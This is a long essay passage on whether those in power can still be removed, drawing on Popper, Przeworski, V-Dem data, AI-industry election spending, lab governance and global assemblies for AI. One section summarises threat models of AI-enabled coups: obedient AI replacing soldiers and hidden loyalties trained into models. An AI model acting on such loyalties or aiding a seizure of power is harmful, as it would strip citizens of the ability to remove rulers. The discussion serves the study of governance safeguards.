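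Alaska has run a smaller scheme since 1982. Its constitution requires the state to put part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund, and the state pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In 2016, after low oil prices had left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he could, because the constitution protects the money in the fund but not the payments to residents. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend. Legislators mostly refused to pay it, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

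## Whether those in power can still be removed

Alaskans mostly haven't got their full dividend back, but the governor who first cut it was out of office two years later. The philosopher Karl Popper would have thought the governor's departure more important. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he complained that political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule. He wanted them to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage.

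### Popper's test

Popper expected some rulers to be bad no matter who chose them, and he pointed out that a majority can vote for a tyrant. In an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he classified states only by whether people can get rid of their government without bloodshed. By that standard, Britain and Denmark are democracies even though they have monarchs, and the German Democratic Republic was not one, despite its name.

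The test requires fairly little of voters, who can notice that a government has failed without knowing what it should have done. Popper did not think elections guaranteed wise policies, and United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* quotes his remark that democratic institutions are not "faultless or foolproof". Surveys of political ignorance therefore weaken his argument less than Condorcet's, though it is still weaker if voters punish governments for bad luck or overlook harm that builds slowly.

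Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* raises an awkward case, in which people who believe in democracy lose office to successors who may not. Popper's test can handle this if it applies to the successors too. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, calls a regime democratic only if people are free both to choose governments and to remove them. A vote that installed a ruler nobody could remove, whether a general or an AI, would meet only the first condition.

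### Why losers accept defeat

Przeworski is better known for a shorter definition of democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses?* ranks this among the most important ideas in political science. The definition draws attention to how odd it is that a government that commands an army gives up office because its opponents got more votes.

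Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, explains this by supposing that a coin toss chooses the government. Even then, the losers may wait for the next toss rather than fight, and the winners may risk another toss rather than provoke a rebellion.

In an invented example, two parties share 100 a term for five terms, and the one in office takes 70. A party that has just lost gets 30 this term. It has an even chance of winning each later election, so it can expect an average of 50 in each of the other four terms, which makes 230 over all five. If it fights instead, it has a half chance of taking all 500 but loses 50 in the fighting, so it can expect only 200. The winning party can expect 270 if it keeps holding elections and 200 if it cancels them and has to fight.

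Let q be the government's chance of winning a fight. Cancelling elections is then worth

500q − 50

which exceeds 270 once q passes 64%. If an army of loyal machines raised q to 95%, cancelling elections would be worth 425. Fighting would be worth −25 to the opposition, so it would do better to submit.

Przeworski adds that each side can tell from the vote roughly how a fight would go, as long as people are about equally strong, but that this is no longer true once the ability to wage war becomes "professionalized and technical". By 1999, when he wrote this, armies had been able to defeat crowds for generations, yet rich democracies still held elections. Part of the reason may be that soldiers are citizens too and can refuse to shoot.

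He also explains why the two sides don't simply agree on fair shares and let a dictator enforce them. No agreement can cover every situation, and a dictator who decides the remaining questions can use that power to weaken everyone else. The dictator's promises become less reliable the longer the arrangement lasts.

### If a seizure of power could last

Most dictatorships have ended, because the dictator died, the generals changed sides or the money ran out. Przeworski and Limongi found that dictatorships in richer countries ended at a rate of 5.7% a year, which implies that they lasted about 18 years on average. If AI surveillance and obedient machines cut that rate to a tenth, the average would be about 175 years. The share of richer countries that were democratic would eventually settle at 71% instead of 96%, even if democracies broke down no more often than before.

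Being able to remove those in power matters more for advanced AI than for most policies. A country can survive several bad governments if it can dismiss each of them, but losing that ability once can leave it stuck with a bad government. Citizens whose labour no longer matters would also have less leverage to regain that ability.

### How well democracies pass

The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg measures democracy with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Forty-four countries were becoming less democratic, up from 12 in 2005, while 18 were becoming more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies.

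That last figure is a rough measure of the danger, because the list leaves out countries whose decline has ended. Some recovered, such as Poland, while others became stable autocracies, such as Russia.

The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. Congress's checks on the president weakened most. The scores for elections held steady because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so Nord and colleagues called the 2026 midterm elections decisive. In November the president's party lost both houses of Congress. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reports that Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54, and won about 255 seats in the House. American voters can evidently still remove legislators. They cannot vote on the presidency again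 until 2028, and removing a president earlier requires the votes of 67 senators.

Hungary shows that voters can sometimes remove a government even after V-Dem has stopped calling the country a democracy, as it did in 2018. Viktor Orbán had weakened the courts, the press and the fairness of elections. In April 2026 he lost after 16 years in power, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026), and he conceded that night. With nearly all the votes counted, Péter Magyar's party had 53.6% to Orbán's 37.8%, and RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* gives it a projected 138 of the 199 seats. That is over two-thirds, enough to rewrite the constitution, which Magyar may need to do to repair the damage Orbán did. But Przeworski found that democracies fall more often when one party holds a majority that large.

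Przeworski doesn't believe there is a worldwide crisis. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with Gultasli, he questioned what it means to say that most people live under authoritarian governments. V-Dem puts the share at 74%, or six billion people, but India accounts for almost 1.5 billion of them, and counting it as a democracy would reduce the share to about 56%. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng also argued in 2024 that expert ratings had become too pessimistic, because measures such as how often ruling parties lose elections had changed little.

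Those measures are closer to Popper's test than V-Dem's index is, and they are more encouraging. But they may not show a decline until it is too late to vote the government out. Przeworski himself thinks American democracy is in real danger. He also describes a dilemma for any opposition. If it protests in the streets soon after losing an election, it looks undemocratic, but if it waits, the government may have become too strong.

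### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors can influence who keeps or loses office through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

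Stan (2026) says in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs with money from OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed state AI rules. Their main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

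After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and the larger network favoured safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Republicans did badly overall, so this does not show that AI money hurt them.

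Voters could still reject the industry's candidates, but a group can influence a legislature without winning many elections. A state politician considering an AI bill will remember the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores, and a member with a safe seat may take calls from a donor. Lobbying attracts even less attention than advertising. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government, up from $260,000 the year before, and Meta spent more than $24 million.

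### Soldiers who cannot refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed over fences to get in, and within three hours all 190 present voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. The court credited the Assembly's success partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

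*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that plotters have always needed many others to cooperate, but that advanced AI could do much of that work, so a coup might no longer need them. A head of state might replace reluctant officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him. An executive or engineer at a lab might train hidden loyalties into models that the government later relied on. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them.

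They propose that labs train their models to refuse to help with coups, even when the labs' own leaders ask, and let independent auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. They also propose that no one person be able to use the most capable systems without oversight, and that several institutions have access to them. They want governments to require that military AI follow the law, and to avoid relying on a single developer.

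Yoon's case shows why the first of these safeguards is hard to specify. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in some circumstances, so a model told to refuse unlawful orders would have had to judge within minutes whether Yoon's declaration was lawful. A simpler rule would be for the model to stop carrying out an order once the legislature or a court has rejected it. The proposals also depend heavily on presidents and lab executives agreeing to limits on themselves, which is a good reason to adopt them now, while nobody knows who would benefit from not having them.

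### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence that AI already helps autocrats comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared news records of local unrest with nearly three million government contracts. After protests, local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology and cameras. Their areas then had fewer protests than they otherwise would have. As a check, the researchers found that weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where the police had bought more AI.

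The contracts also led the companies that won them to develop more software, including products for ordinary customers. Here, repression and innovation strengthened each other, whereas autocracies had often struggled to innovate because their rulers feared the changes innovation brought. In related work, the same researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial-recognition systems in years of domestic unrest.

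These results concern local protests rather than the survival of the national government. China's cameras also did not prevent the Covid protests of November 2022. The protesters changed a policy, but they had no way to remove anyone responsible for it.

### Voting at Facebook

Facebook briefly gave its users a vote. After protests over new terms of service in 2009, it promised a vote on any change that attracted 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if 30% of active users took part.

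| Vote | People who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 665,000 | 74% for the new terms |
| June 2012 | About 343,000 | 87% against the changes |
| December 2012 | About 669,000 | 88% against changes that included ending the votes |

Facebook had about a billion users by the last vote, so a binding result needed 300 million of them to vote, more than twice as many people as had voted in that year's American presidential election. Fewer than one user in a thousand took part, and Facebook went ahead and abolished the votes. It could fairly cite the low turnout, but it had also set the threshold that kept the result from being binding.

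Even a binding vote would have decided only the wording of policies. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so neither users nor other shareholders can dismiss him.

### The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's board, by contrast, had full legal power to dismiss its chief executive. It belonged to a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors soon left the board.

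A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Whether or not the directors were right, they lost for the reason Przeworski gives. The rules allowed them to remove Altman, but the people who could ruin the company supported him.

Anthropic set out to make its own arrangement sturdier. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the company's legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, and that a trust holds a special class of shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and rules meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

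In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, on terms that would give the buyers little control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the seven founders would have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trust would elect most of the board. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust would elect four of the seven directors and can also stop some company decisions. The founders would elect the other three directors. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that if the trust appoints one particular director, or dismisses that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the choice to a staff vote.

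On paper, the trustees can replace most of the directors, who can dismiss Dario Amodei. But the trustees choose their own successors, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the agreement governing the trust is not public. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which would let investors overrule the trustees but give the public no such power.

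The trust may also find its powers hard to use. In October 2026, one of the four board seats it fills was vacant. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and the company's rules at the time let the chief executive break ties. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so they might resist the dismissal of a popular leader, as OpenAI's did.

### Elections, courts, boards and markets

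| Method | Who can remove whom | Grounds | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters remove a government or legislator | Any | Usually every two to five years |
| Court | Judges remove an official | A serious breach of the law | Four months for Yoon |
| Board | Directors remove a chief executive | Usually any | One day at OpenAI, though Altman returned within five |
| Market | Investors or customers withdraw their money | Any | Six weeks at WeWork, but often never |

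Elections are the only method here that gives everyone a vote, but they are slow. At the recent rate measured by METR, AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people) would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between congressional elections. In parliamentary systems, a majority of legislators can usually dismiss a prime minister in days. Przeworski also reports that parliamentary democracies had an expected life of 72 years, compared with 21 for presidential ones.

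Courts can act only on a legal wrong, and a reckless decision may not be one. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, judges can remove a director only after she has been convicted of a relevant crime or ruled disloyal to the company. They must also find that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company, not only to the public.

Market pressure can sometimes force out even a founder who controls the votes. Adam Neumann resigned as head of the office company WeWork in September 2019, six weeks after it published plans for a share sale that investors then refused to support. The pressure worked because WeWork badly needed investors' money, which a highly profitable AI lab would not. Nor would customers have reason to leave a lab over the danger its next model poses to strangers.

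Banking law suggests how an elected government could remove the head of an AI lab as quickly as a board can. American regulators can ban a bank executive from the industry for unsafe conduct that involves dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety, and can suspend the executive immediately while the case is heard. Congress could give an AI regulator similar power over the heads of frontier labs, including on grounds of public safety. A president could misuse this power to install loyal executives, so a suspension should lapse within weeks unless a court agrees to extend it.

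## Which people should decide when the effects cross borders

An American regulator that could suspend the head of an AI lab would answer to American voters, who are about 4% of humanity. The other 96% would face much the same danger from that lab's next model but would have no part in choosing the regulator. A wider vote would not settle who should decide, because someone would first have to choose who could vote.

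### The boundary problem

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings described it in 1956, when colonies were becoming independent and people disagreed about where the new borders should run: "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people."

The 1918 general election in Ireland shows how much can depend on which people decide. Candidates who wanted an Irish republic won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. Unionists won most of the seats in the six counties that later became Northern Ireland, and parties opposed to a republic won easily across the United Kingdom as a whole. Ireland, the six counties and the United Kingdom could each claim to be the people entitled to decide, and holding a referendum to choose among them would have required first deciding who could vote in it.

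The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so the electorate has to include anyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Goodin concluded that this would mean giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impractical, he suggested that outsiders could at least claim compensation for harm.

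The political theorist Arash Abizadeh instead based his argument on coercion. He argued in 2008 that a state must justify its use of force democratically to everyone it threatens. Border guards threaten foreigners as well as citizens, so he thought foreigners should help make the rules of entry. David Miller replied that a closed border is not coercive, because it stops people from doing one thing but leaves them free to do others.

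The two principles give quite different answers for AI built in the United States.

| Decision | Everyone affected | Everyone coerced |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a US lab may release a model that could help someone make a pathogen | Everyone alive | People and companies bound by US law |
| Whom an AI system turns away at the US border | Americans and would-be visitors | Americans and would-be visitors |
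| Whether foreign companies may sell advanced chips to China | Probably everyone | Americans, and the foreign companies that US rules threaten with penalties |
| Whether a US-led AI project disarms other countries | Everyone alive | Everyone alive |

Abizadeh's principle has an odd result here. A Dutch maker of chip-making machines could claim a say in American export rules, but Kenyan villagers who might die of the pathogen would have no say in the model's release. A defender could answer that the villagers have a right not to be endangered, which is different from a right to vote. But people disagree about how much danger is too much, and the villagers would still have no say in deciding that.

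Goodin's principle therefore suits catastrophic risks better than everyday uses, where it could give a Kenyan shareholder a vote on which tutoring software an Ohio school buys. Applied to superintelligence, it would leave Americans with about 4% of the votes on what American labs may build. No American government is likely to accept that, so most practical proposals don't apply the principle in full.

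### A coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition. Members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. They would also have to renounce the use of AI for repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the coalition would gradually admit any country that met its standards, ideally the whole world. Amodei thinks the stakes are military as well as economic, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

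The boundary problem arises again when the coalition decides which countries are democracies. V-Dem, for example, does not classify India as one, so whoever decided on India's membership would determine whether almost 1.5 billion people belonged to the group that makes the rules.

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, doubts that such a coalition could do its job. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), he argues that safety rules need inspections wherever the danger is, including in rival countries, and that people are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. He notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak hospitals and poor cyber defences. He prefers the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the international inspectors who check compliance, because both were designed for rivals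 as well as friends.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less equal precedent than he suggests. It opened for signature in 1968, and it let five countries keep nuclear weapons while asking the rest not to acquire them. China was one of the five, yet it denounced the treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any AI agreement that puts it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States will need threats to get a mutual deal.

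Amodei's coalition is meant to keep China in second place. In September he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that a large American lead might prompt Chinese leaders to act against Taiwan or sabotage American labs before the lead became permanent. A lead big enough to make a long slowdown safe could therefore be big enough to provoke an attack.

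Some groundwork for a deal with China is possible without settling who leads. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use their AI talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a single body that can test models, has authority over national security and has access to top leaders, so even willing negotiators might struggle to get an agreement carried out.

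### Forethought's interim project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if one project built AGI well before anyone else. Someone would have to choose the principles the AI obeys, most obviously the project's governing board. If the AI then rapidly improved itself into a superintelligence, the board might become an unelected world government, with enough power to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up.

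Forethought, a British research group, concludes that designing the board deserves as much care as writing a constitution. It prefers a project run by several democratic governments to one run by a company or a single state. The arrangement would expire after a fixed number of years, when its members would negotiate a new one. Non-member countries would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

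Within the project, larger countries would have more votes, but each country's share of the vote would not change with its population. Otherwise a member could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed shares might eventually become very unrepresentative.

A footnote to the proposal gives a simple argument for including several governments. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize control. If it takes n governments acting together to make the project autocratic, the risk is

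0.2ⁿ

which is 0.16% for four governments. But n depends on the votes. Forethought names eight likely members: the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. If votes followed population, the United States would have about 45% of them and Japan 16%, so two governments would make a majority and the risk would be 4%. Leaders also influence one another, and V-Dem's record of 44 countries becoming less democratic at once suggests that their failings are not independent.

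Those eight countries contain about 9% of the world's people. Forethought thinks leaving out the rest sacrifices fairly little moral diversity. It reasons that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. By the same arithmetic, taking the vote away from every woman in the coalition would reduce representation by just 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The calculation may be some guide to the variety of opinions represented, but it does not justify denying a say to the people left out.

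Forethought's better argument is about feasibility. The United States would probably refuse a global democracy and might then go ahead alone. Forethought says that it holds its conclusions weakly and that they are based only on the world-government scenario. Other considerations could outweigh them. For instance, governments face fewer checks than companies do and might be worse at keeping an AI under control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the related concern that international limits on AI tend to centralise its development and concentrate power.

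Intelsat, the international satellite consortium that Forethought cites, is an encouraging precedent for the time limit. It began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the American member about 61% of the votes. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share at 40%. The United States gave up its majority partly because it needed other countries to build ground stations and buy the service. A project that had automated the economy and disarmed its rivals would not need other countries, so its promise to renegotiate would be much less credible.

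China would have strong reasons to prevent such a project. Forethought thinks excluded countries might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. It hopes benefits and assurances would dissuade them, but those countries would have to trust a board they had no part in choosing.

### The stag hunt

Landemore, the theorist who favours randomly selected assemblies, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want to involve everyone from the start. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. They say American labs are racing one another and defend this by pointing to the race with China.

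Landemore and Tang think the outer race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often treat it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter chases the hare only after losing faith in the others. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

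The payoffs below are invented, with the American one first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **United States races** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

Let p be the chance that China slows. Slowing is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth

6p + 4(1 − p)

so slowing is better once p passes 50%. If Washington thinks the chance is 40%, both sides may race although both would rather not. They need assurance more than force, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness that every side believes.

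Their analysis depends on racing ahead alone being worth 6. If it were worth 12, the United States would do better by racing no matter what China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. President Trump seems to see it that way. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

A government could change its mind about racing if it thought winning was dangerous. Suppose a government that races alone gets 12 if its AI is safe and nothing if its AI causes a disaster. Once the chance of disaster passes one in six, racing alone is worth less on average than the 10 it would get from slowing together, and the game is a stag hunt again. Good evidence about the danger may therefore do more to bring about a slowdown than a vote by any assembly.

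### What a global assembly could enforce

In 2021, organisers made a first attempt at a global assembly, to discuss climate change. They drew 100 points on the map by lottery, giving more populated places a higher chance. Near each point, a local organisation found several willing people, some by approaching them on the street. A second lottery chose 100 members who together resembled the world's population in sex, age, education and views on the climate. They met online with interpreters, and local hosts helped anyone who lacked a good connection.

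At the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November, the members presented a declaration that asked, among other things, for severe destruction of nature to become a crime. The negotiators had no duty to respond, and the declaration had little visible effect on what they agreed. It did lead to a permanent assembly, which was still being set up when Patel and Wilson (2025) described it in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*. Its first subject was climate, and they argue that it could take up AI.

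Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a faster start. Within months, AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do and never do, and would draft a statement from the answers. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies would lead to a global one with power to amend or replace the statement. The online discussions look practical, since Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries.

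The first stage would have a serious gap in mainland China, because OpenAI, Google and Meta do not offer their assistants there. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries, so the drafts might understate real disagreements. She concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. American women had to wait until 1920 for that correction, and people might not have as long to amend a decision to build superintelligence.

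The assembly also could not force anyone to obey. Landemore compares its constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but campaigners and governments cite against violators. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. But governments and companies control those supplies, so the assembly could not cut off the United States unless the chip suppliers agreed.

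An assembly could be useful without such powers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. An assembly might say, for example, that no government may release an AI system it cannot switch off, though inspectors would still have to find out whether any government had done so.

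In an assembly of 1,000 that mirrored the world's population, about 170 members would be Chinese and 40 American. If the Chinese members feared punishment at home, they might repeat their government's position, and Washington would not trust the assembly. Secret ballots would help, though members would still have to speak in front of one another. Everyone would have an equal chance of a seat, but people who disliked the assembly's decisions could not vote its members out.

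### Claims for people without a vote

The United Nations already includes nearly every government, democratic or not. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Their job is to assess evidence and build agreement. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* campaigns to add citizens' deliberations to such diplomacy. That would give ordinary people a voice in the talks, but they still wouldn't have the power to stop a lab.

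Compensation, Goodin's fallback, could be easier to arrange because rivals have agreed to it before. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground in another country, even if no one was careless. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million. A similar treaty for AI would give the US government a financial reason to prevent harm in Kenya, even though Kenyans don't vote for Congress.

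Compensation doesn't help if no one survives to receive it, so for the largest risks outsiders need some influence before a model is released. Ryan wants the countries most exposed to AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks to have a central part in setting testing standards. Kenya, for example, could then object to a weak test for pathogens before the model was released.
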